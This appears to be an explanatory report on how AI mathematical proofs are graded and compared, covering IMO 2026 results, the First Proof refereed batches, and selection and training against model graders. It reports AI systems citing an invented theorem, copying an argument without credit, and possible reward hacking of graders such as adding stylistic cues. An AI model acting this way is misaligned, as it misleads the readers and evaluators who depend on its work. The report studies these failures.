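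Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores in July 2026. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story, reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned any human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes a statement in which Dolinar congratulated Huawei on its 42 points. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

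Xiaohongshu achieved a perfect score with the lightest model in a family of three, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

Official IMO scores from 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare than the USAMO scores, because the same institution marked both years. The best announced score rose from 35 to 42. The exam probably didn't get easier, at least for students, because the score needed for a gold medal, which goes to about one contestant in twelve, fell from 35 to 29. Google's 2025 system scored exactly at the gold boundary, while the two perfect entries in 2026 scored 13 points above that year's boundary. The Nemotron system scored 30 in 2026, which was five points below Google's 2025 score but one point above the 2026 boundary.

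Other teams tested models on the 2026 problems without official graders. *AutoFyn Technical Report* ran five models under the strict completion rule described earlier. A second leading model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) used formal versions of the six problems and gave no partial credit.

| System | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
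| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO |
| Nemotron system | 30 | IMO |
| Claude Fable 5 in AutoFyn | 42 | Model audit, reviewed by medallists |
| GLM 5.2 in AutoFyn | 32.0 | Model audit, reviewed by medallists |
| GLM 5.2 in its developer's coding agent | 20.7 | Model audit, reviewed by medallists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the Humanize harness | 6 of 6 problems | All-or-nothing scoring of formal versions |
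| Kimi K3 in the Humanize harness | 6 of 6 problems | All-or-nothing scoring of formal versions |

The two GLM 5.2 rows differ only in the harness; the model, problems and grading rule are the same. AutoFyn raised the score by 11.3 points, from well below the gold boundary to above it. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.0 points and made no difference to Claude Fable 5's, which was already full marks.

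Some unofficial graders try to follow the IMO's marking more closely. *Magenta* (2026), which pairs written solutions with Lean proofs, had OpenAI's Codex score its solutions alongside several public solutions for comparison, including one from another model, Kimi K3. A former medallist then marked the same solutions independently, with access to national score predictions. By contrast, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models and announced on LinkedIn that each had scored 42.

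### What has to match

Two scores are directly comparable if the problems, attempts, selection, tools, marking scheme, grader and pass mark are the same. Published results rarely meet all seven conditions. The Nemotron system's 30 points and GLM 5.2's 32.0 with AutoFyn come from the same contest, so they are more comparable than most pairs of published scores.

| Condition | Nemotron system, 30 points | GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn, 32.0 points |
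|---|---|---|
| Problems | IMO 2026 | IMO 2026 |
| Attempts | One official submission | An average over several runs |
| Selection | Nemotron models chose each proof from hundreds of drafts | AutoFyn produced the proof without access to its grade |
| Tools | No proof checker, other tools or internet | An agent harness |
| Marking scheme | The IMO's, with partial credit | 0 if an essential step is unproved |
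| Grader | IMO coordinators | A second model, with medallists reviewing its audits |
| Pass mark | None, since the marks are added up | None, since the marks are added up |

The marking scheme is the easiest difference to correct for. The Nemotron system got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Under AutoFyn's rule, those two incomplete proofs would earn 0, so its score would fall to 28 and GLM's lead would grow from two points to four. Converting GLM's score to the IMO's scheme would require reading the proofs, but if the coordinators had accepted everything AutoFyn's graders did, partial credit could only have raised it.

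Model judges overestimated the Nemotron system's score by two points. A similar error on GLM's proofs would halve its corrected lead, which is already smaller than the value of one problem. The results support the claim that both systems reached about the gold-medal level, but not that GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn is stronger.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* makes a much safer comparison, because only the harness changed. When two evaluations differ in several ways, the simplest remedy is to regrade both sets of proofs under one standard. If that is too expensive, running one of the older models on the new test would at least show how much of the change in score comes from the test.

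### What near-full marks can still measure

A perfect score on one IMO sets only a loose lower limit on a model's ability. A model that solves 61% of IMO-level problems would get all six right about one time in twenty, if its successes were independent. Contests are especially poor at separating very strong models. Each model would need to try about 280 problems, the equivalent of 47 IMOs, to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 95% and 99% at the usual 5% significance level.

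Wrongly rejected proofs lower strong models' scores the most, and can also hide small differences between the top models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by five marks out of 168 on the 2026 USAMO, a gap that one harsh grading decision could produce. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof contests are too small to compare models reliably, and uses them only to track the field's progress.

Contests remain useful for measuring weaker systems. Four of the seven models in the 2026 USAMO table scored between 44% and 61%, so they have plenty of room to improve. In AutoFyn's tests, models below the top level failed to solve Problem 3 of the IMO in all 18 agent runs. A small or inexpensive model would stand out by solving it, though the best systems no longer do.

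They can also show what a new harness or training method adds to a model, as with GLM 5.2, or how quickly a system works. The Nemotron system finished each of its four full-credit proofs within 76 minutes of the start of a 4.5-hour session.

Proofs with the same mark can differ in how well they are written. The human graders of the 2026 USAMO found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, because it divided them into clear claims and lemmas. Qwen3.5 often left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to follow.

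## Research problems refereed like journal papers

Systems that get full marks at the IMO can still fail on research problems, but research proofs are much harder to grade. An answer may run to 12 pages and use a method that the problem's author never considered, and few people may know the field well enough to check it. The First Proof project set three batches of ten research problems in 2026 and changed how it judged the answers each time.

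### Batch 1: answers without referees

In February, mathematicians contributed ten statements that they had proved but not published, each with a proof of at most five pages. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system for a week before the organisers released the human proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the answers.

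People discussed the answers on a message board instead. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much an AI had done without a mathematician's guidance. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, adds that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

Nobody could turn such results into a reliable score. A claim of six solved problems might have meant six correct proofs by a model alone, or four correct proofs and two unchecked ones, with a mathematician suggesting the approach.

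### Batch 2: choosing the problems

For the June batch, the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement about how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Gilbert, who contributed a problem, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates.

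In late April, the contributors tried the problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, under an agreement that the providers would keep no data. The tests eliminated two candidate problems. A model reduced one directly to a known result, and a model found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

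Like other filtered benchmarks, batch 2 therefore contains only problems that certain models had failed. This could have lowered the score of Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the scores of the systems built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. That model was not used in the filtering because it was not available without data retention. The effect is probably small, since the filtering removed only two candidates.

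The organisers ran the final test themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help, using only models available to the public. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness each called the same model many times. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

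### Four verdicts

The organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, and most of the refereeing took place over two days at Harvard. Each solution, labelled with a random animal name, went to two or three referees. The referees gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. The editors then combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict.

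| Verdict | Meaning | Counts as solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | No |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | No |

Some referees asked how to distinguish the categories. For a proof with an error or gap, the organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician from the field had fixed it. The proof needed minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough not to check the correction, and major revisions if the referee would want to see it.

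This rule depends on how predictable the correction is. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 2 (2B) had an unclear step that turned out to follow from a textbook formula in linear algebra, so it needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 (10A) had the right approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it, and it received major revisions.

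The instructions also required referees to give any correct, comprehensible solution a verdict of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. 7B passed because its arguments were correct, although the referees agreed that it would not meet publication standards and one complained that it used "admissible" throughout without defining it.

The referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all the recommendations, and only one of the 39 solutions, 7B, received both passing and failing ones. The agreement was closer than in the studies of contest proofs described earlier, but the referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements were less independent.

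The boundary between the two passing verdicts was less consistent. Solutions 7C and 7D each received one recommendation of "essentially flawless" and two of minor revisions, one for citations and one for mathematics, but the editors judged 7C essentially flawless and gave 7D a verdict of minor revisions.

### The results, and why the press reported "six or seven"

| Problem | ProofCouncil (A) | UCLA (B) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (C) | Momus (D) |
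|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | – | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
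| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Solved** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. Momus's result may understate its ability, since its developers found signs of a software fault in at least four calls to the model.

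Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports a score of six out of ten for the best system, which matches the table. Howlett gives ranges, "six or seven" for the same system and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because some answers were on the edge of the minor-revisions threshold.

The published recommendations do not support that explanation for ProofCouncil, since its referees always agreed on whether each of its solutions should pass. The missing answer to Problem 6 is a better reason to count a seventh problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, solved that problem by itself, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. First Proof later reported that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to reach nine, which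 also implies seven in batch 2. ProofCouncil solved six problems, and seven is an estimate of how many it would have solved without the service errors.

The time people spent on a problem poorly predicted whether models would solve it. The contributors of Problem 6 had worked on it for four or five months, but two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Problem 4 took its contributor, Larry Guth, about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing literature in subject or method.

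### A borrowed proof, an invented theorem and a new argument

Problem 2 comes from a question about paper Möbius bands. If you give a strip of paper a half-twist and join its ends, how short can the strip be relative to its width? In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that the length of a smooth band must be more than √3 times its width. Mathematicians already knew of bands with ratios as close to √3 as you like.

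The benchmark problem is to find the same limit when the strip consists of slightly distorted triangles. Each triangle's edge along the side of the strip shrinks, and its other two edges stretch. Schwartz's theorem no longer applies, but his argument can be adapted. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do this fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years.

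Solution 2A adapted Schwartz's proof, in places line by line, and kept his terms and the labels B, T, D and H without citing him. For the other half of the problem, its construction of a band from six triangles surprised and impressed the referees. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have immediately rejected a paper by a human author that failed to credit Schwartz. But because the mathematics was sound, 2A received minor revisions and counted as solved.

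The pass is a fair verdict on correctness. However, ProofCouncil borrowed the main idea from a proof that took Schwartz about four years and translated it into a new setting, which is useful but much easier than finding it. A reader who doesn't know about the borrowing might think ProofCouncil came up with the idea.

Solution 4C, by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, failed because it relied on a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited. Problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that cover the second box once overall and never enlarge a two-dimensional area. The task is to prove that, if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, the first box must be large in one of two specified ways. The solution deduced this result from a theorem that was essentially the same statement, and attributed that theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth.

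The deduction was trivial, so a grader who trusted the citation would have had little to object to, but the referees knew the literature and rejected the solution. They also rejected 4A, although it made some progress and included a clear statement that the result had not been proved. Under the four verdicts, an honest partial answer therefore had no advantage over one that relied on an invented theorem.

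Solution 5A is the clearest success. Problem 5 concerns an equation for a randomly fluctuating string with fixed ends, where the string gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The push acts at only one height, so it is too irregular for the standard methods. The contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one equilibrium.

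ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion differently. It used the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the total effect of the push over short intervals of time. The bound let it treat the push as a small change to the same equation without a push, whose equilibrium is a known Gaussian distribution. It then showed that, after any positive time, every event with probability zero under the Gaussian distribution also has probability zero for the string. This result is stronger than the corresponding step in the human proof, and uniqueness follows by a classical argument. All three referees called 5A essentially flawless, though they asked for clearer exposition and a citation where it uses the lemma.

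### Other ways to count the same verdicts

Because First Proof publishes its verdicts and a list of attribution problems, readers can apply other rules to the same solutions. The third row in this table counts a verdict of minor or major revisions as a failure. The fourth row excludes passing solutions in which a referee reported a mathematical error or gap, and the fifth excludes passing solutions that did not cite a relevant work.

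| Rule | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Solved by any system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major revisions also pass | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Organisers' rule | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Only "essentially flawless" passes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No mathematical fault reported | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| No missing attribution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

ProofCouncil's score ranges from two to seven for the same proofs, depending on the grading standard. The "essentially flawless" standard also counts missing citations, which were the only reason referees marked 1B and 1C down to minor revisions. The fourth row is therefore the right one for readers interested only in mathematical faults.

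Failing every solution with missing attribution would be a poor rule. It would fail both 5A, which did not cite the lemma where it was used, and 2A, which copied an argument without credit. Yet it would pass 2C, which borrowed the same argument from Schwartz but cited his paper as background for something else. If wrong citations also led to failure, 2C would fail too, leaving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one solved problem.

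A rule that required a complete answer would have failed both Solution 3A and the contributors' own solution to Problem 3. The problem concerns a weighted average of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find every p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Solution 3A proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed it as correct and new, although it missed the connection to a known conjecture on which the human solution rests.

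Changing the grader can also raise the count. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems in September and reported ten passes. The harness's own model verifier accepted nine as full solutions, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. In a separate run, models that reviewed their own intermediate results rejected only 3 of 831. When a fresh verifier rechecked 206 of the accepted results, it rejected 20. Those 206 were not a random sample, but the result suggests that referees might not have accepted all of Ansatz's proofs either.

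### Batch 3: three marks and a penalty

In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that about 30 referees again worked double blind, but gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution instead of a single grade. A proof with a missing citation could now get full marks for correctness and a low mark for attribution.

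The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that a blank scored 0 and that a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. Batch 2 had not penalized wrong proofs. The negative marks were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

| System | Main models | Correct | Adequate citations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | 7 | $1,888 |
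| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 4 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | – | about $2,000 |

Every problem had at least one correct solution. ProofCouncil solved three that GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. With only ten problems, this is weak evidence that the ProofCouncil harness is better, and ProofCouncil cost more than 50 times as much. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than the model did alone.

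Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in the test, solved none of the problems. However, it had solved the formal versions of all six 2026 IMO problems, where a proof that cites a nonexistent theorem fails.

The rise from batch 2 is hard to interpret because the problems, the models and the scale all changed. The pass mark also requires the referees' scores to average at least 0.5. A proof scored 1 and 0 by two referees would just pass, but one scored 1, 1 and −1 by three would average 0.33 and fail. Under the earlier system, editors could weigh the reasons behind such a disagreement.

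### When guessing pays

Anthropic's harness, Siege, submitted answers to only five of the ten problems. Three of the five (60%) were correct, compared with 40% of MerLean's submitted answers, but MerLean had more correct answers in total, with four. The published count treats blanks and wrong answers the same way.

Suppose that a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a blank earns 0. If a system's proof has a probability p of being correct, submitting it earns an average of

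p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong proof loses 1 point and a blank answer scores 0, the system should submit a proof only when its estimated probability of being correct, p, is above 50%. Below that, it should leave the answer blank. If a wrong proof loses c points instead, the system should submit only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

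The break-even point also depends on the score for a correct proof. If a proof with small faults gets only 0.5 for correctness and a wrong one gets −1, submitting is worthwhile when 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above two thirds.

A system built to solve as many problems as possible gains nothing by leaving a problem blank, because even a proof with a 1% chance of being correct slightly raises the expected number solved. Negative marks discourage guessing only if developers and readers care about the total score.

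The ranking can depend on the scoring rule. The next table gives 1 point for each correct solution and subtracts 1 for each submission that is not correct. The referees' actual scores are more fine-grained, so the totals are only an illustration.

| System | Correct | Not correct | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | +8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | +4 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
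| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege moves ahead of MerLean. If Siege had submitted the five answers it withheld and only one had been correct, it would have matched MerLean's four solved problems, but its total score would have fallen to −2.

Penalizing wrong proofs makes sense in research because they waste experts' time. The referees of 8A spent a long time on a claimed fact that they thought was probably true but could not find in the literature. However, a system can benefit from leaving answers blank only if it can estimate its chance of being right. Five submitted answers are too few to show how well Siege does this.

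### Measuring quality among correct proofs

The referees' exposition scores are overall judgements by specialists, which are expensive to collect. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) try to measure some aspects of quality automatically. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 contest problems with known final answers and compares two models on a problem only when both have solved it correctly. Without this condition, a weak model could score well with short, elegant proofs that are wrong.

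| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | How much a model can shorten the proof without changing the argument |
| Computational ease | How well the proof avoids long calculations and case checks |
| Cognitive simplicity | How easy the ideas are to follow |
| Diversity | How many different methods a model uses in four attempts |
| Adaptivity | Whether the model can solve the problem by a method the user requests |

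The researchers measure conciseness by dividing the number of words in a proof by the number in its shortened version. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5, while a 300-word proof that shrinks to 250 has a ratio of 1.2 and counts as more concise. Differences of 10% or less count as ties. Comparing ratios is fairer than comparing lengths because some problems need longer proofs.

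Diversity is measured by entropy, which depends on how evenly a model's correct attempts are spread across methods. It is 0 if all four attempts use the same method, log 2 if two use one method and two use another, and log 4 if all four differ.

Most of these quality measures correlated only weakly with accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs averaged 3.5 times the necessary length. Qwen3.5-397B did better on quality than its low accuracy would suggest, and GLM-5 did worse than its fairly good accuracy would suggest. Asking for a particular style changed how concise, computational and simple the proofs were, but often made them somewhat less likely to be correct.

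Petrov and colleagues treat only one of these five measures, adaptivity, as having a direction that is always better. For the others, the better direction can depend on the reader. An expert may want a short proof, for example, while a student needs the missing steps.

ProofRank's conciseness measure would catch some of the faults that First Proof's referees complained about. Solution 9B spelled out that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, and 1B was at times so pedantic that referees lost track of the argument. But the measure could also favor proofs that omit useful explanation. A referee of 6C wrote that the proof followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". An explanation of why a strategy works may add nothing to the logic, so a program that shortens proofs could remove it. ProofRank also doesn't measure attribution.

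### Do exposition and attribution belong in the score?

A proof is valid whether or not it credits anyone, and an editor could quickly add the missing reference to Schwartz. One can therefore argue that exposition and attribution matter only for publishing mathematics, and that deducting points for poor writing or missing credit would make models look worse at mathematics than they are. First Proof's rules are partly consistent with this view. In batch 2, poor writing and missing credit could not make a correct, comprehensible proof fail, and in batch 3 the count of solved problems depends only on correctness.

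A proof often relies on a citation for part of its argument, and a bad citation then leaves a mathematical gap that should count against the correctness score. Solution 4C is the most obvious case in the referees' reports, but others were harder to spot. Solution 3C attributed two key lemmas to papers that do not contain them, and a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply an open conjecture. Solution 5C cited a result to show that a property holds for every starting point, but the result covers only almost every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble noticing the error.

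Exposition matters to correctness when it prevents a referee from checking the argument. One referee thought that only a limited number of experts could understand 10A. The referees also noticed that solutions across systems explained routine steps in great detail but were vague about the hardest ones, which wastes the reader's time and can hide a gap. Other complaints were only about polish, such as the odd adverbs in 7D, and there is little reason for those to affect whether a problem counts as solved.

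A proof that fails to credit earlier work can still be correct, but the result is harder to interpret. Referees of 1B and 1C noticed that the arguments resembled published work by the mathematician Dan Turetsky, but could not tell whether the model had used that work or found the idea independently. Jiang and colleagues argue in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that a research claim needs a literature search and proper attribution as well as a correct proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied its October release of new results, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future papers.

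Separate marks are therefore better than a combined one, provided that citations a proof depends on count towards correctness. Separate marks also let readers set their own requirements. In batch 3, ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations, so six or seven of its ten solutions met both standards. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions and four with adequate citations, so between one and four met both.

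## Scores when a grader also selects or trains the proofs

Most of the graders described so far evaluate a proof only after a system has submitted it. Many systems also use a grader earlier, to choose one proof from many drafts or to supply the reward in training. If the same grader then scores the submitted proofs, its mistakes are no longer random, because selection or training has favored proofs that this grader accepts.

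### Choosing one proof from many drafts

Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are correct, and a grader passes 90% of correct drafts and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones, so half of the drafts that pass are wrong.

Now suppose the model writes 16 drafts for each problem and submits one that the grader passes. Each draft has an 18% chance of passing, so the chance that all 16 fail is 0.82¹⁶, or about 4%. The measured score is therefore about 96%. Only half of the submitted proofs are correct, so the true score is about 48%.

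Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let s be the probability that a draft passes, and c the probability that it passes and is correct. With n independent drafts, the probability of submitting a correct proof is

(c/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of passing drafts that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. More drafts increase only the second, so the true score in the example cannot exceed 50%.

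| Drafts per problem | Problems with a correct draft | Score the grader reports | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 55% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 96% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 50% |

Selection raises the true score here from 9% to 48%. But the earlier correction formula for grading errors can't recover the true score from the reported 96%. It gives (0.96 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 107%, because its error rates describe ordinary drafts, not selected ones.

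Many systems submit the draft with the highest mark instead of a random one that passed. The result then depends on how many of the top-scoring drafts are correct. Iyengar found that choosing answers by several graders' combined score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of short-answer problems, compared with about 81% when model judges only accepted or rejected them. On GPQA, a set of science questions, choosing by combined score reached only about 43%, less than using a single judge's verdict.

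### When drafts and mistakes are not independent

A model's drafts for the same problem usually succeed or fail together, because some problems are much harder for it than others. In the extreme case, the model always solves 10% of the problems and never solves the rest. For each problem it can't solve, it writes 16 wrong drafts, and the grader has an 81% chance of passing at least one. The grader therefore gives the model a score of 83%, although its true score is 10%.

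The grader's mistakes can also cluster. Suppose the drafts are independent again, but the grader accepts every wrong draft on one problem in ten and none on the others. It still accepts 10% of wrong drafts overall. With 16 drafts, the reported score is now 80%, while the true score is 71%. The grader's average error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much selection inflates a score.

Both kinds of clustering occur in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of its attempts at problems from the MATH collection. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time, but Iyengar calculates only 61% from the measured success rates. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Judges' mistakes also overlap. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking a majority of nine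 verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

A pass is also less trustworthy on a hard problem. With the grader from the example, 90% of passing drafts are correct when the model gets half its drafts right, but only 8% when it gets one in a hundred right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical answers that human experts rechecked. Passes were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to get one, and model judges underestimated how often passes were wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) showed for programming tasks that the best number of attempts can be zero if a false pass does enough harm.

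### Better graders do not always choose better proofs

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) from NVIDIA and the University of British Columbia studied how well models grade proofs and how well they choose among them. A different team wrote *RefGrader*.

They tested graders on 204 contest proofs with human verdicts, and on solutions to 19 hard final-answer problems. Half of those solutions had the right answer, so about half of the solutions accepted by a random grader would too. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, using the majority of five verdicts.

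| Grading prompt | Accepted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General step-by-step check | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| OPC, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| GIMO, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

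With the general prompt, more than four in five of the proofs the grader accepted were wrong. With the GIMO prompt, which tells it to report every flaw, the grader rejected most of the bad proofs but also some good ones. The team then trained the grader by rewarding it for matching human verdicts in *The Open Proof Corpus*. After training, the two prompts gave similar results on proofs.

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct under the OPC prompt, but the share of accepted final answers that were correct rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the random variation between runs. The trained grader also accepted far fewer right answers. Some of the solutions it rejected despite their right answers may have had real gaps, but if the grader had become better at mathematics, a smaller share of the answers it accepted should have been wrong. Mahdavi and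 colleagues suspect that training mainly taught it to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold.

A proof's topic and style can help predict whether it is correct. The team trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs, and it judged 75.3% of a test set from *The Open Proof Corpus* correctly, compared with 70.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. It did well partly because most geometry proofs in the set were wrong, and because OpenAI's models, which wrote more correct proofs than others, often separated sections with a line of dashes. A system trained against a grader that relied on such cues could earn a higher reward by adding dashes.

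Improved grading also didn't reliably lead to better choices of proof. In one experiment, the grader wrote several judgements of each proof, and the model then picked the most convincing one. Among GPT-OSS-120B's accepted proofs, this raised the share that were correct from 46.3% to 54.5%, but it did not help the model choose the best proof from a batch. This is probably because the choice depends only on how the grader ranks the proofs, not on how high its marks are.

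Averaging more judgements of each proof improved the choices, up to about 32 judgements. Marks from 0 to 7 had no consistent advantage over pass-or-fail verdicts at finding a correct proof, although they were better at finding the best incorrect one. This partly conflicts with ProofGrader's success at choosing from 16 drafts, but one of the two test sets had only 29 problems, and 15 had no correct draft.

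The team also asked GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven, so it graded about 85% of the proofs correctly but was wrong every time it accepted one. With 24 drafts per problem, a system that used these verdicts to select a proof would have presented a flawed proof as a solution to at least one of the two problems. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts did not fix this.

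### DeepSeekMath-V2: training against a grader

A grader can influence proofs even more when its marks are the reward in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way, using a grader called the verifier.

The team collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems and had a model write proofs. Experts marked a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and mark it, with a higher reward the closer its mark was to the expert's. The verifier works without a reference solution, and a proof that cites a result must also prove it.

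With this reward, if a proof deserves 0, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving 0 for an error that doesn't exist. The team therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the verifier's marks did not change. Kong and colleagues later used a similar reward to train the judge for AdvancedMathBench.

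Next, the team trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would mark highly, and to assess its own proofs. The verifier's mark for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment the other 24%. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
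| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a fault in its proof than for omitting it, if the verifier finds the fault. A wrong proof that the verifier marks 1 still gets the full reward if the generator rates it perfect.

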